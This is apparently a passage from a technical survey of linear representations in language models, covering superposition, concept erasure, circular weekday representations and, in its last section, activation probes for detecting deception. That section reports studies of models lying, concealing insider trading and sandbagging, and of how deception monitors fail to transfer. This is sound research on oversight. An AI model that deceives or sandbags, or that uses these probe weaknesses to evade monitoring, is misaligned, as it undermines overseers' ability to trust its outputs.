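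The objection does not affect other parts of the theory. Park, Choe and Veitch compared their word pairs with 100,000 random pairs, so high dimension cannot explain why the real pairs lined up. Acharya and colleagues also found a pattern that fits the formula for the steering vector. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in high-variance directions, while concept directions in activations tended towards low-variance ones, and did so more than random directions in 13 of 17 models. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ would produce this shift because it shrinks the high-variance components most.

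### More features than dimensions

A 4,096-dimensional activation space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but text has far more properties worth tracking. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

Three features can share a plane if their vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and its vector also serves as its probe. If one feature is active, its probe gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If two are active, their probes give 0.5 each and the third gives −1. A threshold of 0.25 classifies both of these cases correctly. But if all three are active, the vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works only if the features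 are sparse.

In general, the probe for feature i returns zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) plus interference, which is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a model needs to keep this interference small. They assume that linear representation holds exactly, that at most k of m features are active in any text, and that strengths lie between −1 and 1. The decoder must recover every strength with an error below ε, whichever features are active.

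If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Among all the feature strengths that would reproduce the activation, the decoder finds those with the smallest total absolute value, and these match the true strengths exactly.

Linear decoding requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The lower bound requires ε to be above k^(3/2)√5/√m.

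The proof of the first part uses random representation vectors, which also serve as the probes. With d = 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions, some choice of vectors keeps every pairwise dot product below μ. Setting μ = ε/k limits the interference from k active features to ε. The proof of the lower bound uses a table of the products bᵢ · aⱼ. With few dimensions, the table has low rank and must contain many large entries off its diagonal. Some probe then responds to at least k other features with the same sign, and a text in which exactly those features are active would make it give a wrong reading.

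The table applies these formulas to a million features, with ε = 0.5.

| Active features | Any decoder, k ln(m/k) | Linear, necessary, (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | Linear, sufficient, 4k² ln(m)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 5,526 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 22,105 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 88,420 |

The two middle columns omit unknown constants, so only their growth is meaningful. From 10 to 20 active features, the first of these columns grows by a factor of 1.9 and the second by a factor of 2.9. The last column gives actual numbers of dimensions that suffice.

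For a fixed number k of active features, capacity grows exponentially with dimension. With k = 5, this construction fits about 28,000 features into 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million into 8,192. But with k = 10, it guarantees only 12 features in 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 that perpendicular vectors would allow.

These guarantees cover the worst combination of features, and typical texts cause less interference. Suppose that about 100 of 16,384 features are active, as in Chen and colleagues' sparse autoencoders, and that the features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and strength 1 when active. The interference on a probe then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A monitor for one harmful feature would raise a false alarm on about 0.07% of activations. Reading all the features at once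 would produce about 11 false positives per activation.

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features, each with its own threshold, as long as k is below √m. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to a linear probe therefore does not substantially raise capacity.

Real features also tend to occur together, which can make interference helpful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, and the compressed vectors had at most 1,000 coordinates in the reported examples. With tight compression or a penalty on large weights, the networks learned similar directions for related words, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If the correlations are strong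 enough that the features vary along only d independent directions, a linear decoder can recover all of them, however many are active.

A probe that relies on such correlations can fail when they change. For example, a deception probe might respond partly to features that accompanied deception in its training texts but may not accompany it in deployment texts.

### Erasing a concept

Removing a concept from activations gives a sharper test of linearity than reading it. As the equal-means theorem established, no linear probe beats a constant guess exactly when the class means coincide. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

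r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean and W = Σ^(−½) whitens the activations, with Σ their covariance across all classes. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten.
2. Use the projection P to keep only the part along the whitened differences between class means.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from x.

With two classes, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ (w · (x − μ)) / (w · δ),

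where w is the Fisher direction. The edit measures the concept with the best linear filter and removes it along the mean difference.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variances within each class were 100 and 1, δ was (2, 2) and w was (0.02, 2). Let the classes be equally common and the overall mean zero, so the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At the mean (1, 1), w · x is 2.02 and w · δ is 4.04, so LEACE subtracts half of δ and moves the mean to zero. The average squared size of the edit over both classes is about 4. Deleting each activation's component along δ also equalises the means, but the average squared size of that edit is 52.5 because it removes much of the unrelated variation in the first coordinate.

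The size of an edit affects how much other information survives in the representation. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Using LEACE to remove part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

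The two-class formula also provides a direct test of linear representation. Adding any multiple of δ to x leaves r(x) unchanged. Suppose a concept only adds varying amounts of one vector a to activations that are otherwise independent of it. If the class means differ, δ is a multiple of a, so LEACE removes all information about the concept, and even a nonlinear probe can't recover it. If a nonlinear probe still succeeds after erasure, the labels must affect the activations in some other way. The concept might be represented along a curve, or the labels might correlate with several features that have different directions.

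### What nonlinear probes recover

Linear erasure can leave a concept completely readable. Suppose one coordinate is equally often 1 and −1 in honest answers, and equally often 3 and −3 in deceptive ones. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear probe beats a constant guess on cross-entropy loss. But the square of the coordinate is 1 for honest answers and 9 for deceptive ones, so a quadratic probe with a threshold of 5 makes no errors.

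*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to such probes. Quadratic classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal means and equal covariance matrices. For polynomial classifiers of degree N, the average of every product of up to N coordinates must be the same in each class. The paper's eraser, quadratic LEACE, gives every class the same mean and covariance while keeping the average squared change to the activations as small as possible. In the example, it doubles the honest values and multiplies the deceptive ones by ⅔, so all answers end up at 2 or −2 and the classes become indistinguishable.

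This edit requires knowing each answer's class, which a developer monitoring new text does not know. It can also add information about the class. If the values in both classes originally lie between 0 and 255, stretching only one class can push values beyond that range and reveal the label. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on erased data and observed this effect in two modern architectures. These networks learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their error fell below that of networks trained on the original images. They call this backfiring and conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable. Linear erasure slowed learning in every network they tested.

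In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured what remains of a concept in language models after it is erased. Of their 119 settings, 80 used image attributes. The other 39 combined 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters with three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of a person in a biography, and the safety of a response. They erased each concept from a middle layer and then trained a new probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

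The paper's own method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation to weaken the probe's signal. It moves activations only in directions along which nearby natural activations vary, and it limits the size of each step. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a correction for the largest differences in covariance. The table gives results for the 39 language-model settings, counting only edits that lowered accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, by at most 3 percentage points.

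| Erasure method | New probe's accuracy above always guessing the commonest class | Settings within 0.5 points of that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance correction | 8.9 points | 16 of 38 |
| The same, then nonlinear edits in any direction | 9.8 points | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 of 37 |

Covariance differences evidently account for much of what LEACE leaves behind. The correction removes only two directions, so covariance may also explain some of the remaining 8.9 points. The methods cover slightly different settings, because some edits damaged the second concept too much.

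The results also vary widely between the concepts included in the average. Avitan and colleagues report that linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, so almost all of the remaining signal came from gender and safety. Gender was the hardest to remove without damage because it correlates strongly with profession. This is consistent with a label depending on several features, each of which might still be linear, but the probe results alone are not enough to distinguish that from a curved representation.

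Even an average of 0.0 points is a result for only one kind of probe, whereas LEACE's guarantee covers every linear classifier. A larger network, or one trained on more than the 7,200 examples available here, might recover more. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the activation, since a network could in principle store the concept in encrypted form.

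## Features arranged on circles, curves and clusters

A concept that survives linear erasure may lie along a curve. Researchers have reported circles or curves for weekdays, months, years, colours and numbers, and call them representation manifolds. A plot of seven weekdays in a circle could be evidence for any of three findings:

- The average activations for a concept's values lie on a curve, in a sensible order.
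- The stretches of curve between those averages stand for intermediate values, and ordinary text produces activations there.
- The model computes its answers by operating on the curve, for example by rotating around a circle.

Each needs its own test. For weekdays, the evidence for the order is strong, but most recent evidence is against the other two.

### The weekday and month circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a two-dimensional feature cannot be split into two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. Any other feature is irreducible. A two-dimensional Gaussian is always reducible,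 because its coordinates along the principal axes are independent. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are irreducible, because if one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, and no rotation removes this dependence.

Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which should be low for an irreducible feature. For seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon, this share is about 2/7, since no line passes through more than two corners. Seven separate clusters can therefore count as irreducible, so the test does not establish that a circle is continuous.

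To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order in GPT-2, as did the groups for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Few other groups were interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

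They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a unit circle.
2. Replace the day's point on the circle with another day's.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

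In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, which is about chance.

### What a linear probe can read from a circle

Seven linear probes can pick out the days of the week on a circle, but no single direction puts them in calendar order. If the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, their projections onto Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Turning the direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

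This limit applies only to a flat circle. The average activations for the seven days of the week can span up to six dimensions. If they span all six, a linear probe can assign them any seven values, including 1 for Monday through 7 for Sunday. The best linear probe confined to the plane of the circle explains 66% of the variance in those numbers. Adding two coordinates that go around twice per week raises this to 87%, and adding two more that go around three times raises it to 100%. A linear probe can therefore predict the day's number even when the days form a circle in the directions of greatest variance.

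In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest that curves bend through extra dimensions because this lets the next layer compute nonlinear functions with a weighted sum. For example, if a model represents a value z as (z, z²), the next layer can compute any quadratic function of z with a weighted sum and a constant. In their three-dimensional plots, Mistral's weekday and month loops are both visibly distorted in ways that a two-dimensional plot hides.

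Their theory treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them. If similar values have similar directions and different values have different ones, the representation has the same topology as the concept: a range of numbers becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a set of m discrete values becomes m points. They also show when length along the curve is meaningful. Suppose the cosine similarity between nearby unit vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values. The squared distance between the vectors is then

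2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

so equal steps in the concept cover equal lengths of curve. For years in GPT-2, the rank correlation between the calendar and position along the curve was above 0.99.

### How word statistics produce circles

Circles also appear in models that do no arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found them in word embeddings trained only on which words occur near each other. In such models, the dot product of two words' learned vectors approximates how much more often the words co-occur than chance would predict.

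Suppose the table's entry is 2 for a season paired with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce it exactly:

- spring: (1, 0, 1)
- summer: (0, 1, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0, 1)
- winter: (0, −1, 1)

The third coordinate is a mean offset, and the first two place the seasons on a circle.

The general result needs only translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two words depends only on the distance between them in the cycle. The principal components of the embeddings are then sines and cosines. For m evenly spaced words, the coordinates of word k come in pairs proportional to

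√λₙ cos(2πnk/m) and √λₙ sin(2πnk/m),

where λₙ measures how strongly the table varies at frequency n. If the lowest frequency dominates, the words form a near-circle, and higher frequencies add ripples. A sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, gives an open curve instead. One component runs steadily from early to late, the next separates the middle from both ends, and later ones oscillate faster with smaller amplitudes.

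These predictions closely matched both the word embeddings and the activations in large language models. At moderate embedding sizes, the month circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together. Their explanation is that the time of year also affects many other words. For example, December and January can end up close together because both occur near "snow".

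*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky. Such arrangements may have causes other than word statistics. Prieto and colleagues also found curves in small networks with uncorrelated inputs, and attribute those curves to tasks that required the network to encode a value.

A ring can also result from the way activations are averaged. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a hidden variable that moves among eight states. If the activations retain traces of the previous state, each state's average shifts towards its neighbours' averages, and this alone produces a ring. The researchers therefore used only text from before the first change of state. The true order still fitted better than all 2,519 other possible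 circular orders of the states. In two control models, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

### Curved representations of an inferred distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied quantities that can vary continuously, unlike weekdays, which have only seven values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Sarfati and colleagues describe this as an implicit belief about μ and σ.

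When μ ranged from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. They traced another when σ varied with μ fixed at 500. A classifier with one weight vector for each of nine means could still identify the mean, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked only for nearby means, and its performance fell with distance.

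Curvature explains both results. Suppose the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a quarter of a unit circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Raising the mean moves the activation up near 300 but left near 700. A probe that measures height therefore separates neighbouring means well near 300 and poorly near 700.

The straight line between two averages also leaves the curve. In the example, the activation for 500 is (0.71, 0.71), but the midpoint of the line is (0.5, 0.5). When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations for 300 along the straight line towards those for 700, the predicted distribution reached a mean of 500 but had far too large a spread. An equal mixture of the original distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread much closer to the original 100, which is evidence that the curve between the averages is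 meaningful here.

The effects of μ and σ also did not add, as linear representation assumes they should. Adding the change in activation due to μ alone to the change due to σ alone gave predictions for new combinations of the two that did not match the true averages. One could treat the pair as a single two-dimensional feature, but its surface is not the sum of two curves. This evidence all comes from lists of numbers, so beliefs expressed in ordinary language may have a different geometry.

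### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Engels and colleagues found that weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activation for the early phrase moved towards Sunday and the one for the late phrase towards Tuesday, which is consistent with position on the circle representing continuous time.

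In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. If the gaps between days held meaningful values, some inputs should produce activations there.

Time of day barely moved activations within the plane of the weekdays. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The rest shifted activations towards the previous or next day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

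Gupta and colleagues checked whether the small shift affects the model's sense of time, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it equally far along the difference between late and early activations, a direction outside the ring, changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

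As prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became more evenly split between the two days, activations moved towards the centre but stayed close to the angle of one of the days, so they did not fill the gaps between clusters either. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for prompts with no uncertainty. The pattern was clearest for days two or three apart, because the clusters for neighbouring days are hard to separate.

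In natural text, differences in context can hide the gaps between weekdays on the ring. The researchers took 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday and used about a third to find the plane of the ring. In the rest, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. To find the cause, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted that excerpt's average activation across the seven. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter therefore came from the context, which shifts all seven days by roughly the same vector. This is close to what linear representation predicts, with one term for the context and another for the day.

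Earlier work had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect on later layers. Gupta and colleagues also tested for this by changing the weekday's activation slightly at layer 2 and measuring the effect near the end of the network. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at them.

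| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large along the ring but small in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. It partly reflects changes in the output scores of the weekday names, although a weaker pattern remained without those scores. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not know what causes low sensitivity or how reliably it indicates that an activation is natural. The tests on time, uncertainty and web text are therefore stronger evidence for separate clusters.

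### Why steering looks smooth at layer 28

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had found evidence that seemed to favour a continuous ring. They also used Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28. Moving an activation along the curve shifted probability steadily from one day to the next. Distances between the seven averages along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a similar curve fitted to the model's output probabilities. The correlation was 0.89 when the distances between the averages were measured in a straight line. Both correlations use only the averages, so they are not evidence about the space between them.

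Gupta and colleagues reproduced the smooth change at layer 28. At layer 2, however, equal steps around the ring barely changed the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Let 0 stand for Monday and 1 for Tuesday, and suppose each layer replaces a position x with 3x² − 2x³. The two days stay where they are, but a point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.002 after six. A point at 0.6 moves to 0.998 after six. An early edit therefore ends up near one of the two days, while a late edit can stay between them because few layers remain to move it.

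In the weekday questions, the edit at layer 2 acts on the token for the day named in the question, while the edit at layer 28 acts on the token from which the model produces its answer. Moving the answer token's activation along the curve before about layer 18 did not change the answer. The ring at layer 28 is thus a ring of possible answers. A point between Monday and Tuesday may just mean that both answers are probable, so it does not imply that the model represents a time between the two days.

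The calendar order holds in all of these tests. Mean differences between days are also unaffected, because they depend only on the averages, not on what lies between them. The results may not extend to concepts with continuous values, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues left for future work. For weekdays, the theory of Modell and colleagues predicts seven clusters if the concept has seven discrete values.

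Other concepts form clusters. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", followed by a question about one of them. The activation after the question depended mainly on that fact's position in the list, and much less on the name. Zhou models this activation as the sum of a vector for the context and a fixed vector for the fact's position. In new lists of four facts, adding the difference between two position vectors to activations made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never did.

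### Whether models compute with the curve

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds six to August's number, 8, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate six months around a circle from August, although that would be a natural way to do modular addition.

The researchers located the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The month in the question formed a circle at its own token, but they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Copying part of the activation from one prompt to another gave more direct evidence. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended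 to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so rotation around a twelve-month circle would give them the same representation. But the activations for these sums produced different numbers when copied into addition problems. When the copied activation came from a month question the model had answered wrongly, it still contained the correct sum in 63% of transfers, so in those cases the model went wrong in converting the sum to a month.

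The addition itself does use circles, but with different periods. Layer 18 represents the sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and longer, which suit decimal numbers. The addition depends mostly on just 28 of the layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers.

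The interventions by Engels and colleagues therefore don't establish whether the later layers rotate around a circle or add numbers. Replacing Monday's point with Friday's at the day's token changes which day those layers receive, so the answer would change in either case. Rotation may still occur elsewhere, since the experiments used slightly different models and Feucht and colleagues studied only addition.

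Adding noise to a representation has the same limitation. In *Shape Happens*, noise in the subspace containing a curve that represents dates and times cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise in a random subspace changed it by at most 0.5 percentage points. The model evidently uses information in that subspace, but noise would also destroy that information if the points formed separate clusters instead of a curve.

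In some tasks, models appear to compute with a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). The model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve, and attention heads "twist" such curves as part of the calculation. By contrast, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model compares numbers using a linear representation of their size.

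*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. Quantities that could be computed from the current token were represented as one-dimensional curves, while those that required combining information across the text had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Models doing the same task also differed in method. For indentation, the twisting was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

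## Linear probes for truth, deception and harm

A probe for deception is most useful if it also works on kinds of lies missing from its training data. Many probes separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly on texts like those in training, but fail on a different kind of lie. One possible reason is that deceptive answers are spread along a curve or in scattered clusters that no flat boundary can separate from honest answers. Another is that a direction that works for both kinds of lie exists, but training found a different one. A more flexible probe would fix the first problem, while the second calls for different training data.

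### Telling a curved feature from a wrong direction

Two experiments help separate these explanations. The first trains a nonlinear probe on the original data and tests it on the new data. If curvature was the problem, this probe should beat the linear one. The second trains a fresh linear probe on part of the new data and tests it on the rest. If this probe succeeds, a flat boundary is enough and the original direction was wrong.

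Negation provides a simple example. Suppose the first coordinate averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second averages 1 if the statement would be true without the word "not", and −1 otherwise. Both have Gaussian noise with variance 1. The two averages are equal for affirmative statements and have opposite signs for negated ones, so the mean difference between true and false statements is (2, 2) for affirmative statements and (2, −2) for negated ones.

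| Probe | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on affirmative statements: (1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Best nonlinear probe, trained on affirmative statements | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Linear, trained on negated statements: (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Linear, trained on both: (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The nonlinear probe does no better because the best boundary for affirmative statements is already flat, and those statements don't show which of the two coordinates will matter later. A linear probe solves the problem once the training data also includes negated statements.

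### Early truth probes

Researchers encountered this problem soon after they began probing language models for truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to predict from activations whether a statement was true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built a classifier, the mass-mean probe, from the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, Marks and Tegmark found that this probe did worse than logistic regression on Llama-2-7B but about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. A variant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix, which makes it the Fisher probe.

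Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this failure using two directions, similar to the two coordinates above. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated. A linear probe can therefore handle both kinds of statement, provided its training data include both.

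### Deception probes that learned the wrong direction

*Beyond Liars' Bench* includes both diagnostic experiments. Its probes use activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and were tested on lies from four settings, in which the model claimed to be human or an AI when it believed otherwise, denied knowing a user's gender after learning to keep it secret, chose wrong answers to questions in a harmful context, or denied having hazardous knowledge. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four settings and two layers.

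| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 |
| Two-dimensional probe based on Bürger and colleagues' directions | 0.48 |
| Quadratic probe | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression after a follow-up question | 0.41 |
| The same, trained on half of each test set | 0.93 |

The last two probes read the final token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. They read the same input but were trained on different data, so their scores, which rise from 0.41 to 0.93, give the fairest comparison. The quadratic probe was more flexible than the linear one but did slightly worse.

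Some of the failures were systematic reversals. When the model denied having hazardous knowledge, the logistic probe scored 0.13 to 0.14. The direction it had learned separated those answers well but with the wrong sign, so reversing its scores would have given about 0.87.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for better directions within the original training data. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception. The probes' AUROCs were 0.706 on a trading agent's reports that concealed insider trading, 0.874 on its later answers when questioned about it, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Linear probes trained on each of these three test sets, and evaluated on held-out parts of it, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

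A probe trained on the test set could succeed by using a cue specific to that set, so Yoo and Skapars added a stricter experiment. They searched the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations for a small subset that would transfer. At each step they added the component that most improved the AUROC on the target data, but always fitted the probe's weights to the role-play labels.

| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
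|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Eight to fifteen components were enough on average, and the resulting probes performed nearly as well as those trained on the target data. The role-play examples evidently contained a useful direction, but ordinary training gave too much weight to others. Selecting the components with the most variance, or those the original probe weighted most, did not work on the two harder test sets.

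The search requires target labels, so a developer facing an unknown kind of lie could not use it. In the last row, a language model instead read the most extreme examples for each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. This closed 78% of the gap for the insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. The experiments cover one model and one source of training data.

A single word can mislead a probe. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that a probe for high-stakes situations flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit".

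### Which truth probes transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. They built five sets of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets of about 1,200 statements each, and an ethical set of 4,000. They also used three existing sets on role-played deception, insider trading and sandbagging.

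Two other datasets separate lying from merely saying something false. For sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question on its own, then again after a user with impressive credentials proposed an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the user's expectation and counted as a lie.

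Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own data set. The probes for the five types of statement also worked well on one another's data and on some of the three older sets. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. In the expectation-inverted set, the lies are literally true statements, so a perfect detector of literal falsehood would score 0. These probes therefore tracked neither literal falsehood nor the broken expectation.

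A linear probe trained on all the sets together performed about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set. The narrower probes therefore cannot have failed to transfer because of curvature.

The joint probe's success does not show that the model has one general concept of truth. Suppose one kind of lie shifts only the first coordinate by 2 and another shifts only the second by 2, with unit noise in both. A probe along (1, 1) detects each with an AUROC of 0.84, although the two shifts have nothing in common. The same probe would do no better than chance on a third kind of lie that shifts only a third coordinate.

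To find shared and separate directions, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. The first direction alone had an accuracy ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading examples. After the shared directions were removed, probes trained on single data sets still worked on their own data but performed near chance on the others. The researchers conclude that there are directions at every level of generality, though they also suggest that the general ones may be sums of specific ones. If so, a monitor trained on every known kind of lie could still miss a new kind.

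Further training of a model can change which probes transfer. In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes for factual and ethical truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the versions trained as chat assistants, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59. Developers should therefore retest probes after updating a model, even if the probes' training data have not changed.

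### Comparing probes by the scores they give

To explain which probes transferred, researchers first compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide because it counts every coordinate equally, including those in which the activations barely vary. The covariance-weighted version, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, corrects for this:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

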